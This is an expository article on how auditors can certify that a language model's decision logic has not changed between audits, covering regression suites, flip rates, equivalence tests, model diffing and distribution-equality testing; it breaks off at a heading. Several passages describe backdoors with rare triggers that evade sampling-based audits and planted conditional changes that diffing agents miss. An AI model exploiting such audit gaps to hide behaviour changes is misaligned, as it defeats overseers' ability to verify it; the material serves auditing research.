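# Certifying That a Learned Model's Decision Logic Has Not Changed Between Audits

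## What would have to stay the same

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs probabilities for what comes next. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine that function, and developers set them by training. Nobody writes down the rules by which the model answers, so anyone who wants to know how it treats, say, job applicants from different countries has to test it. An audit is a test of this kind done from outside. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes it as a measurement of a system's output against a normative standard by someone other than the system's maker.

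An audit measures a model at one time, but people rely on the result for much longer. In New York City, a bias audit of a hiring tool counts as evidence for up to a year. During that year the provider may train the model further, compress it or move it to other machines, often under the same name. The old result still applies only if the model's *decision logic* is still the same. Decision logic is whatever inside the model determines how its outputs depend on its inputs, including inputs that nobody has tested. "The same" can mean at least four things, and a model can be the same in one sense and different in another.

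### From a prompt to a reply

Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The network passes these lists through its layers. Each layer multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. In most current models, a step called attention also mixes information between positions in the text. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with each prompt, while the weights stay fixed.

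After the last layer comes one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 they are about 87%, 12% and 2%. Software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. A 300-token reply takes 300 rounds, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the reply.

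What a user reads depends on both the weights and the serving stack. The stack consists of the hardware, the inference software that runs the network on it, the routing that sends each request to a machine, the sampling settings, the system prompt (instructions that the operator puts in front of every conversation) and any settings for how long the model reasons before it answers. Users reach all of this through an endpoint, a named address at which a provider serves a model.

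Even an unchanged endpoint gives slightly different numbers from one request to the next. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and recorded the log probabilities of the reply's first token at T = 1. The values fluctuated around their averages, partly because providers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can change the order in which numbers are added. Computers round as they add, so this order affects the last digits. Successive requests also run on different machines, which adds to the variation. A test for exactly equal outputs would therefore fail a model that had not changed.

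### Three kinds of change

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model. The developer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form that needs fewer computing resources, leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it to give W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, but a LoRA of rank 8 (B has eight columns and A has eight rows) trains only 65,536 numbers. The product BA still has an entry for every position in W, so training few numbers can still produce a large change. The provider can also keep B and A in a separate file, in which case checking the original weight file would not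 reveal the change.

*Quantization* stores weights at lower precision, which saves memory and often time. Developers commonly release models with 16 bits per weight, which allow 65,536 different values; four bits allow 16. If a group of weights shares a grid of 16 levels from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.2374 becomes 0.2, the nearest level. The file stores only the level number for each weight and the step size for the group. The error is 0.0374, about 16% of the original weight, and no weight within the grid's range can be off by more than 0.05. Quantizing a model introduces billions of such errors, which later layers may average out or amplify. Some schemes also round the activations.

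*Serving changes* leave the weights alone. The provider may install new inference software, switch to different chips, edit the system prompt or lower the temperature. Chauvin and colleagues list an edited system prompt among model changes, but it counts as a serving change here because the weights stay the same. Facchini uses the term "version drift" when the identifier still denotes the same model but the provider delivers it differently, and "product drift" when the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. The two can look alike from the outside because the response gives the same model name.

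### Four senses of "unchanged"

A claim that a model has not changed could mean any of these:

- *Same weights.* Every learned number is equal, in the same architecture.
- *Same outputs on every input.* The usual term is functional equivalence. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) defines it as the same input-output mapping across the entire domain. For a language model the output is a probability distribution over replies, and the domain is every possible prompt.
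- *Same internal representations.* The activations match on the same inputs, either number for number or in their geometry, meaning which inputs lie close to which.
- *Same mechanism.* The network gets from input to output by the same procedure. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, split a mechanistic explanation into an algorithm and the place in the network where that algorithm sits.

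Equal weights are the most demanding requirement. If the weights, architecture, inputs and arithmetic all match, the calculation gives the same results, so the other three requirements are met too. Few of the other requirements on the list guarantee any of the rest, as a network small enough to work through by hand can show.

The function ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider two networks, each with one input x, two hidden units and one output:

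f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x)

g(x) = 6·ReLU(−0.5x) + 1·ReLU(2x)

The network f has incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 2 and 3. The network g has incoming weights −0.5 and 2 and outgoing weights 6 and 1. No weight of f equals the weight in the same place in g, yet both networks give 2x when x is positive and −3x when x is negative. For example, both give 8 at x = 4 and 12 at x = −4. We can turn f into g by swapping the order of the hidden units, then multiplying each unit's incoming weight by some positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by that number.

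The activations also differ. At x = 4, the hidden units have activations (4, 0) in f and (0, 8) in g. At x = −4, they have activations (0, 4) in f and (2, 0) in g. Ignoring the order of the units does not remove the difference, because in f the nonzero activation is the same size for both inputs, while in g it is four times as large at x = 4 as at x = −4.

A network's weights can change in other ways without changing the function it computes. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, duplicate a hidden neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add an idle neuron whose outgoing weight is zero. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives a pair of networks that compute the same function with different numbers of layers. According to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), reordering and rescaling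 are the only changes that preserve the function for some ReLU networks. For those networks, but not for many others, equal outputs on every input imply equal weights up to these two operations.

Now give f a third, idle unit, ReLU(x − 9.9), with an outgoing weight of 0. Then set that weight to 100. One number has moved and the rest have not. For every x up to 9.9 the output is what it was. At x = 10 the new unit holds 0.1, which contributes 100 × 0.1 = 10, and the output jumps from 20 to 30. A tester who tried a million inputs between −9 and 9 would have found no difference, and would have been right about every one of them. (How large a change a clean result can exclude is a statistical question, and it depends on which inputs the tester drew.)

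In this example, the hidden activations are the same before and after the change on every input, including x = 10, where they are (10, 0, 0.1). Only the weight that multiplies them is different. A network's function can therefore change while its hidden representations stay the same, and the comparison of f and g showed that the reverse is also possible. Braun and colleagues prove the general version of both results for two-layer linear networks. They also took a non-linear (ReLU) network that classifies handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden activations on 1,024 training images to form a picture of two elephants. The predicted labels stayed the same across the entire training set. Comparing activations at every layer, including the logits, would catch the change in the toy network, but only if the test inputs included x = 10.

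Researchers' descriptions of mechanisms summarize how a network does one task, so two networks can fit the same description while differing in everything it leaves out. A description that included every number in the network would determine its outputs.

### Same answers, different algorithm

Identical answers do not establish that two models use the same mechanism. The best-known published example is in *The Clock and the Pizza*, where Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. The task has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so all of them can be checked. Two of the networks, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to a constant, reached perfect accuracy.

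Both networks place the numbers 0 to 58 around circles. According to Zhong and colleagues, the network with ordinary attention then runs what they call the Clock algorithm, which treats the two inputs as angles, adds the angles by multiplying coordinates, and reads the answer from the direction of the sum. The constant-attention network runs the Pizza algorithm, which averages the two points to get a midpoint inside the circle and works out which slice of the circle contains it. This algorithm doesn't need to multiply the inputs, only to take absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily.

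The formulas for the score of a candidate answer c, given inputs a and b, are close relatives:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The constant w depends on how the numbers are arranged on the circle. Both scores peak at the right answer. Pizza's extra factor is the same for every c, so it does not change the ranking within one circle, but it shrinks all the scores when a and b are nearly opposite each other. On a clock face, for example, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums differ. The trained network compensates by using several circles at once.

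That weakness makes the difference measurable. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the number embeddings to their six main components, which amount to three circles, the Clock network still answered every question correctly, but the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. How well a formula fits a network's scores is weaker evidence of which algorithm the network uses. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%, but *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) calculates that even on artificial data from a pure version of either algorithm, the other's formula explains 81%.

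The two networks are the "same function" only in the sense that they give the same top answer to every question. Their scores differ, and so would their probabilities. An auditor who compared only the answers would therefore call the networks identical and miss a difference that comparing probabilities would reveal.

Researchers also dispute whether Clock and Pizza are two algorithms at all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes them as two implementations of one abstract procedure, just as two programs can both perform breadth-first search, one with a linked list and one with a queue. For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the two original networks, trained hundreds more, and found the same disc-shaped pattern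 in the first layer of both types. They believe the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

The label matters less to an auditor than the fact that people can disagree about it even when they have the weights. "Same algorithm" means little until someone fixes a level of description, and even then there may be no single answer. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network on a logic function, searched it exhaustively, and found that two different algorithms both passed a standard causal test perfectly. The gap between 100% and 91.4% after the cut does not depend on what the algorithms are called.

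### Untested inputs and later changes

Auditors have reason to care whether two models with matching outputs use the same decision logic, because they can't check every input of a language model and providers do alter models. If the outputs matched on every input and nobody altered either model again, a difference in logic probably wouldn't matter, since no applicant or patient would be treated differently.

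Models that agree on all tested inputs can still differ on untested ones. The models in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) learned to classify strings of parentheses from data that fitted two rules equally well, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring correct nesting. Models with perfect accuracy on familiar data differed in which rule they followed. The string ")(" distinguishes the rules because its brackets are equal in number but incorrectly nested. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, make the same point with the function |x|, which matches a repeating zigzag wave between −1 and 1. At x = 2, |x| is 2 and the wave is 0.

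Two models that give the same output for every input can behave differently after the same update. The earlier functions f and g are equal for every x, but rounding every weight to the nearest whole number changes only g, because the weights of f are already whole numbers. The weight −0.5 in g becomes 0 or −1, depending on the rounding convention, and the output at x = −4 changes from 12 to 0 or 24. Fine-tuning can also make the two functions differ. After one small training step on the example x = −1, with the same target and step size, the output of g at that point moves about 3.6 times as far as the output of f.

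Language models show this effect too. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on English and Korean text, and a reference model (the "oracle") on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the measured difference was close to zero. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, it regained the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The models' outputs may still have differed on prompts outside the test data. Even so, an auditor who certified "no Korean" from outputs would have given the same certificate to models that respond very differently to a few hundred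 steps of training.

Lehman and Stanley's experiments limit how far one can generalize. They fine-tuned networks for |x| on positive inputs only, moving the slope down to 0.25 and back 20 times, and then checked the negative side. Hand-built networks that encode the symmetry once kept the negative side largely intact, while conventionally trained networks lost it much faster. The hand-built networks lost their advantage when the training target was a sawtooth. How much the internals matter therefore depends on the next change, which an auditor usually does not know in advance.

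### Five views of what to compare

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to measure. Many auditors compare *answers*, as do developers who run regression suites (fixed sets of test prompts given to both the old and new versions). Answers reach the people affected, and anyone with access to an endpoint can collect them. Facchini's definition of an audit reflects this view.

Chauvin and colleagues compare *output probabilities*. They count two endpoints as equivalent only if both give the same distribution of responses to each prompt, and they use log probabilities because these carry more information than sampled tokens.

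Anyone who has the model files can compare the *weights* directly. If every number matches, no hidden unit at 9.9 can have changed. If the numbers differ, the size of the difference is hard to interpret, as f and g show. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) defends a refined comparison that first normalizes the weights to remove the effects of rescaling and reordering.

The case for *internal representations* draws on *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025). They study two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, pixel for pixel, with very different internals. Varying a single weight in one network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, while similar changes to the other mostly garble the image. They are writing about generalization and learning, not audits, but this view depends on their claim that identical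 outputs can hide a difference in what a model will do next.

Finally, interpretability researchers want to compare *mechanisms*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that activations in isolation do not explain behavior, and that one has to trace how components affect each other across layers. Comparing mechanisms appeals to auditors because it could help them assess a model on inputs they have not tested. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that fully understanding a model may make it possible to predict its behavior on unfamiliar data, but concedes that detecting failures to generalize is still a significant challenge for current methods.

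## The case for comparing answers: regression suites

Models affect people through their answers. If a company screens job applications with a model, the applicant gets an acceptance or a rejection, and it makes no difference to them which weights or mechanisms produced it. An auditor can check whether a new version still treats applicants as the old one did by giving both the same applications and comparing the results. A regression suite makes this comparison with a fixed set of prompts.

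A suite also works on any model that will answer a question. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, describe a regulator who has certified a model and worries that it may change later. The regulator can reach the model only through an API, an interface for sending prompts and getting replies, so can't compare weights or activations. Even people who have the files can't always compare activations. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of open models. Both versions in every pair could answer the same questions, but last-layer activations could be compared for only three pairs, because the old and new layers had different widths in the other two.

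A suite with Korean prompts would have caught the return of Korean in Lee and colleagues' experiment if it had been rerun after the further training that brought the language back. Before that training, the outputs of the model that had lost its Korean closely matched the oracle's, though it then relearned the language much faster than the oracle did. Someone who compares answers can accept that such hidden differences exist and still hold that the time to act is when they affect the model's outputs. This reply works as long as the tester hears about every update or reruns the suite often enough to catch the updates nobody reports.

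### How to run a suite

The tester chooses the prompts before seeing the new version and freezes them, along with the system prompt and sampling settings. Both versions answer every prompt, the same scorer marks all the answers, and the tester compares the two marks for each prompt.

Small departures from this procedure can change the results more than an update does. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) kept one model's replies to a set of grade-school maths problems fixed and changed only the rule for extracting the final answer. Measured accuracy rose from 23% to 57%. Singh also found cases in public leaderboard records where the original model and its compressed version had answered different questions, so their results could not be paired.

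Even a well-run suite will show some changed results when the model has not changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, twice on about 25,000 questions with the same command. On 1.3% of the questions, the model was right in one run and wrong in the other. Switching the inference software, the type of chip or the number of chips raised the figure to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Testers therefore need to run a null test, which compares the old version with itself, before drawing conclusions from differences between versions.

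Comparing one answer per item is also unreliable when the model samples its replies at random. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each, and counted an item as changed only if its success rate differed between the models by more than the variation between repeated answers would explain. A conventional single run at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, missed 179 of the 425 changed items (42%). Of the 329 changes it showed, 83 (25%) were noise.

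*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because that changes the behavior being tested. Asking each question several times is safer. In one of the paper's worked examples, collecting ten answers per question instead of one on a 198-question test reduces the smallest change the test can reliably detect from 13.2 percentage points to 7.5.

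### What an average hides

Suppose a suite has 1,000 items and both versions score 80%. The item-by-item results could look like this:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 740 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 140 |

The averages are equal because 60 items went from right to wrong and 60 went from wrong to right. In total, 120 items flipped, or 12% of the suite.

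An item that goes from right to wrong is a *negative flip*. Sheng and Lu define the negative flip rate as the probability that the new version is wrong, given that the old one was right. Here the rate is 60/800, or 7.5%. One of their examples is a question about the loudest animal on Earth. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but its successor, Qwen3, answered "howler monkey".

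Such cancellation is common. Singh gathered 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two scores were exactly equal in 145 of them, but 128 of those still contained flips. In the most extreme case, on a 198-question exam, the compressed model got 34 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong, though exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on a test that small. An overall gain can also hide a decline in one subject. In Cacioli's study, Llama 3.1 beat Llama 3 by 1.6 points overall, but it got reliably worse on more physics questions than it got better on.

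Researchers disagree about what to do with flips. Kübler and colleagues argue against using the flip rate as an alarm, because an unchanged model's answers can flip too. They look at the direction of the flips instead. If the new version is as accurate as the old one, each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so the tester checks whether there are more losses than chance would plausibly produce (an exact one-sided McNemar test). Sixty losses in 120 flips are no evidence of decline. The probability of getting so many losses by chance falls below 5% once there are 70 losses and 50 gains, which is a two-point drop in accuracy.

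That is a sensible test for a customer who wants to know whether quality has dropped. It is less useful for certifying that decision logic has not changed, because one applicant's gain does not help another who is now rejected instead of accepted. For certification, the 12% matters, and it should be compared with the flip rate in the null test. If two runs of the old version differ on 20 items, and the old and new versions differ on 120, most of the 120 are due to the update.

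### How much a clean result rules out

Now suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts that might lead a model to reveal personal data, and it never does. If the true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent random draws, the probability of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

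A thousand clean prompts therefore still allow a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day on a service that gets a million such requests daily. The limit applies only to the population the tester drew from. In the toy network whose extra unit switches on above 9.9, a million clean random inputs between −9 and 9 would support a limit of three in a million within that range, but no limit at x = 10.

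When both versions make mistakes, the tester needs to know how small a difference the suite could have detected. This depends on the standard error, which is roughly how far a result on this many items typically is from the true value. For paired right-or-wrong scores with no net change, Kübler and colleagues derive a standard error of √(flip rate / n), which is √(0.12/1,000), or about 1.1 percentage points, in the 1,000-item example.

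The minimum detectable change at 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors, the multiple that *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses. It is the sum of 1.96, which keeps false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of catching a real change that large. For the example suite, this is a change in accuracy of about 3.1 points. Treating the two scores as independent rather than paired would give 5.0 points from the same data. Miller calls the improvement from pairing "free", since it takes no extra questions.

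More than half the time, this test would miss a version that was truly two points worse. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there is none, or as Singh puts it, "Detection is not certification". To support a claim of sameness, the tester has to presume that the versions differ until the data show otherwise.

*Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) describes a pair of one-sided tests as perhaps the most widely used procedure for showing equivalence. The tester declares a margin, say two points, and assumes at first that the versions differ by at least that much. The tester then uses one test to check whether the data rule out the new version being worse by two points or more, and the other to check whether they rule out its being better by two points or more. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the tester can call the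 versions equivalent within two points. This amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference fits inside the margin. In the example the interval runs from −1.8 to +1.8 points, so the new version passes at a margin of two points and fails at one.

The 1.8 points are the equivalence bound, the largest change in accuracy compatible with the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* cautions that a bound computed from the data only excludes larger changes. To call two versions equivalent, someone must also have set a margin beforehand, meaning the largest change they would consider harmless. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none came with a numerical margin declared in advance.

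The example also passed at a two-point margin by luck, because the measured difference was exactly zero. With 1,000 items and 12% flips, two versions of equal true accuracy would pass only about 14% of the time. An 80% chance of passing takes about 2,570 items. Singh's formula gives only 1,855 because it sets the chance of passing each of the two tests at 80%, which leaves about a 60% chance of passing both. Halving the margin to one point would quadruple the number of items needed.

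All these figures assume independent items. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 100 questions in ten paraphrases each, and the model always gets all ten right or all ten wrong. Then the suite has only 100 independent items. The limit after zero failures rises from 0.3% to 3%, and the minimum detectable change from 3.1 points to 9.7. Real suites fall between these two extremes. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times larger. The standard remedy is to resample whole questions rather than single paraphrases, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does.

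Small permitted changes can also add up. If a provider releases ten updates, each within 1.8 points of the one before, the last could be 18 points from the version the auditor tested. Comparing every new version with the audited one avoids this, provided someone has kept the audited version or its recorded answers.

### Testing for a shift by betting

A tester who checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first significant difference will get too many false alarms. Richter and colleagues designed a test that allows an auditor to look after every batch of prompts. It needs a scorer that gives each response a number between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that the old and new versions' scores follow different distributions. A small neural network, trained on the earlier batches, assigns a value φ between −½ and ½ to each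 score. Every new prompt then multiplies the auditor's wealth by

(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε

If the two distributions are the same, no betting strategy makes money on average. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so an auditor who announces a change at that point has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however often they check. If the network learns to gain 1% per prompt, the wealth reaches 20 after about 300 prompts. The tolerance ε makes every bet slightly unfavorable, so that betting on differences too small to matter does not make money.

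Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks and set the tolerance to the difference that changing only the sampling settings would make. The test detected all five models in every run. One of them, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

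The test is good at finding broad shifts in something the auditor already knows how to score. Richter and colleagues say that it is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that only a rare trigger sets off. It compares overall score distributions rather than scores on individual items. In the 1,000-item example, both versions get 800 ones and 200 zeros, so there is nothing to win by betting and the test would miss all 120 flips. Wealth that stays low does not establish equivalence, for the same reason that a non-significant difference doesn't.

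### Finding changes that nobody thought to score

An auditor can wait until the models have answered before deciding what to look for. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) group a large bank of prompts by topic and have both versions of a model answer them. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and writes a hypothesis about how the versions differ. Another language model then rates how well each of a set of new responses fits the hypothesis, without being told which version wrote it. The researchers accept the hypothesis if these ratings distinguish the versions better than chance, after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

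To check the pipeline, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the uninstructed model. In every run, at least one hypothesis from an unrelated topic identified the persona, and on average 65% of the topics produced such a hypothesis. By the 3/n rule, 36 successes out of 36 are still consistent with a miss rate as high as about 8%. The researchers had picked personas that show up clearly in free text, so this bound holds only for personas like these.

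They then tried three real changes. The first was training a Llama model on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step. The second was editing ten facts in a Llama model's weights, and the third was an attempt to make a Llama model forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that held up, with the number tested at the top of each column.

| Change | Personality statements (135) | Sentence openings from Wikipedia (50) | Questions about common misconceptions (15) |
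|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

After editing, the model tended to drift into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union when asked about other things. One of the edited facts concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania. A conventional benchmark, which measured only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on the personality statements, showed almost no shift.

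The bottom row shows that the results depend heavily on the prompts. An auditor with only the personality statements would have tested 135 hypotheses and confirmed none, although the model had become somewhat worse at completing factual sentences. Pope and colleagues take the zero as a sign that their pipeline does not produce false positives. Comparing a model with itself would have tested this better, since these two models do differ.

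A better way of reading the responses might reveal more. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, software groups similar differences, and a language model summarizes the groups. The second passes the responses through a separate "reader" model fitted with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, with only a few active at once. The method then picks out the features that are active more often on one version's responses than on the other's. Because the activations come from the reader and not from the versions being audited, this is still a comparison of answers.

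Across three pairs of models, the two methods were about equally good at predicting which version would show a given trait on 500 new prompts. The language model's descriptions were more general. For example, both methods detected that a preview release of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used more tables than the stable release, but the autoencoder method described this as more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed the difference, finding tables in 13.9% of the preview's responses and 0.7% of the stable release's.

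Both methods failed on a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that had been fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. They detected real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed responses, but not the assumption. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the 1,000 prompts could have elicited the assumption and that none of the responses showed it, so no method of reading those responses could have found it.

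### Letting an agent choose the questions

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to avoid relying on fixed prompts by using what they call diffing agents. The agent is a language model that writes prompts, sends them to both versions, reads the replies and writes new prompts to test for possible differences, for up to ten rounds. The researchers instruct it to presume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. They ran it 50 times per pair of models, each time from a different seed prompt.

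Some of the differences it found would be hard to catch with a conventional suite. When asked for a fast way to compute Fibonacci numbers, Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently used matrix exponentiation, while Gemini 3 Pro consistently used fast doubling. Both algorithms are correct, so a scorer that marks answers right or wrong would record no change.

The agent rarely raised false alarms when the two models were identical. The researchers also planted changes, using hidden instructions that took effect only when the prompt met some condition. The agent was much better at naming the changed behavior than at naming its trigger. In one test, mentioning an animal changed how the model indented Python code. The agent reported that one model used four spaces and the other two, but did not connect this with animals. In another test, the trigger was a spelling mistake, which none of the 50 seed prompts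 contained. The finding the researchers quote from that test was about how the models answered "Are you Gemini?", not spelling.

The agent also missed the altered Gemma model's assumption about the user's gender. It correctly reported that the model had become terser and used less formatting. Google DeepMind attributes the miss to the test model's training, which had left other differences that were easier to notice. This is a fair defense, and any one of those differences would justify refusing to certify the model as unchanged. But an auditor who needed to know whether terseness was the *only* change would have got the wrong answer.

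A regression suite can reveal differences only on the questions it contains. This is a problem in practice, as in 2025, when Anthropic's own evaluations failed to show faults that its users were reporting. Active search by an agent partly addresses it. The agent helps when a change leaves traces that it can follow up. In one of the planted tests, the model answered short English prompts in French, and the agent varied the prompt length until it found the cutoff. A backdoor triggered only by a particular password leaves no such traces, because every wrong guess gets a normal reply. Random sampling doesn't solve this either, since a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million takes about three million prompts for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once.

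Searching with an agent also loses the statistical guarantees. The 3/n rule and the equivalence bound require prompts drawn at random from the population that matters, and an agent does not choose its prompts at random. Fifty searches that find nothing therefore set no limit on how often the new version misbehaves in use. How informative they are depends on how often the same agent finds planted changes of the same kind, and so far it has been worst at identifying the conditions that trigger a change.

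A tester can combine the methods by letting an agent search for differences, adding its most revealing prompts to the frozen suite, and estimating how common each difference is from a random sample of real requests. The tester still needs a prompt that exposes the change. Asking what to wear to a wedding might have revealed the altered Gemma model's assumption, but Kempf and colleagues found that even suitable prompts rarely did.

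## The case for comparing output probabilities

Two versions of a model can give the same answer with very different probabilities. Suppose a hiring model rejects an application with 95% probability before an update and 55% after it. At temperature 0, both versions reject the applicant, so a regression suite run at that setting shows no change. At temperature 1, the new version accepts the applicant 45% of the time instead of 5%.

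In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) ask whether an endpoint gives every possible reply the same probability as a reference does, where the reference can be a set of published weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date. Chauvin and colleagues adopt this standard and argue that providers should disclose any systematic difference, whatever its cause, because it could affect applications and research that rely on the endpoint.

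The standard is attractive because it covers everything a model might do. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of replies. If it is 0.01 for some prompt, the probability of a refusal, a rejection, an insult or anything else that nobody thought to score can have changed by at most one percentage point on that prompt. A regression suite can support such a claim only for the traits it scores.

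Comparing probabilities also has a practical advantage over a suite, because training tends to shift a model's probabilities even on unrelated prompts. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code and tested it only by having it continue Wikipedia passages. After 42 training steps, their test already detected the change more than half the time. Such a shift isn't guaranteed, as the toy network with the extra hidden unit showed, but ordinary training seldom confines a change so narrowly.

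### Comparing two samples of text

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are 128,256²⁵⁰ possible replies of 250 tokens, too many to write out the whole distribution. Gao and colleagues compare samples instead. They send the same prompts to the reference and the endpoint several times each, with the same sampling settings, and measure how similar the completions are with a *string kernel*, which counts the positions at which two completions of the same prompt have the same token.

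They then calculate the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the endpoint sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

Suppose the reference returns "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the endpoint returns "the dog sat" and "a dog sat". The two outputs in each pair match in two word positions. Pairing each reference output with each endpoint output gives 2, 1, 1 and 0 matches, an average of 1. Before scaling, the MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

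To find out whether 2 is unusually large, the tester can shuffle the completions between the samples and recalculate. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original. Four completions can be split into pairs in only three ways, and the other two both give −1, so the p-value is 1/3. Four completions are far too few to show a difference.

The test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text.) In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints failed, meaning they differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. The Llama 3 8B endpoint run by the search company Perplexity was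 about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Cai, Shi and colleagues later found weaknesses in the test (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025). They mixed the outputs of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with those of a compressed version. When the compressed version supplied 20% of the replies, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, it detected the compressed version less than 20% of the time, even when that version supplied every reply.

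### One letter in, one token out

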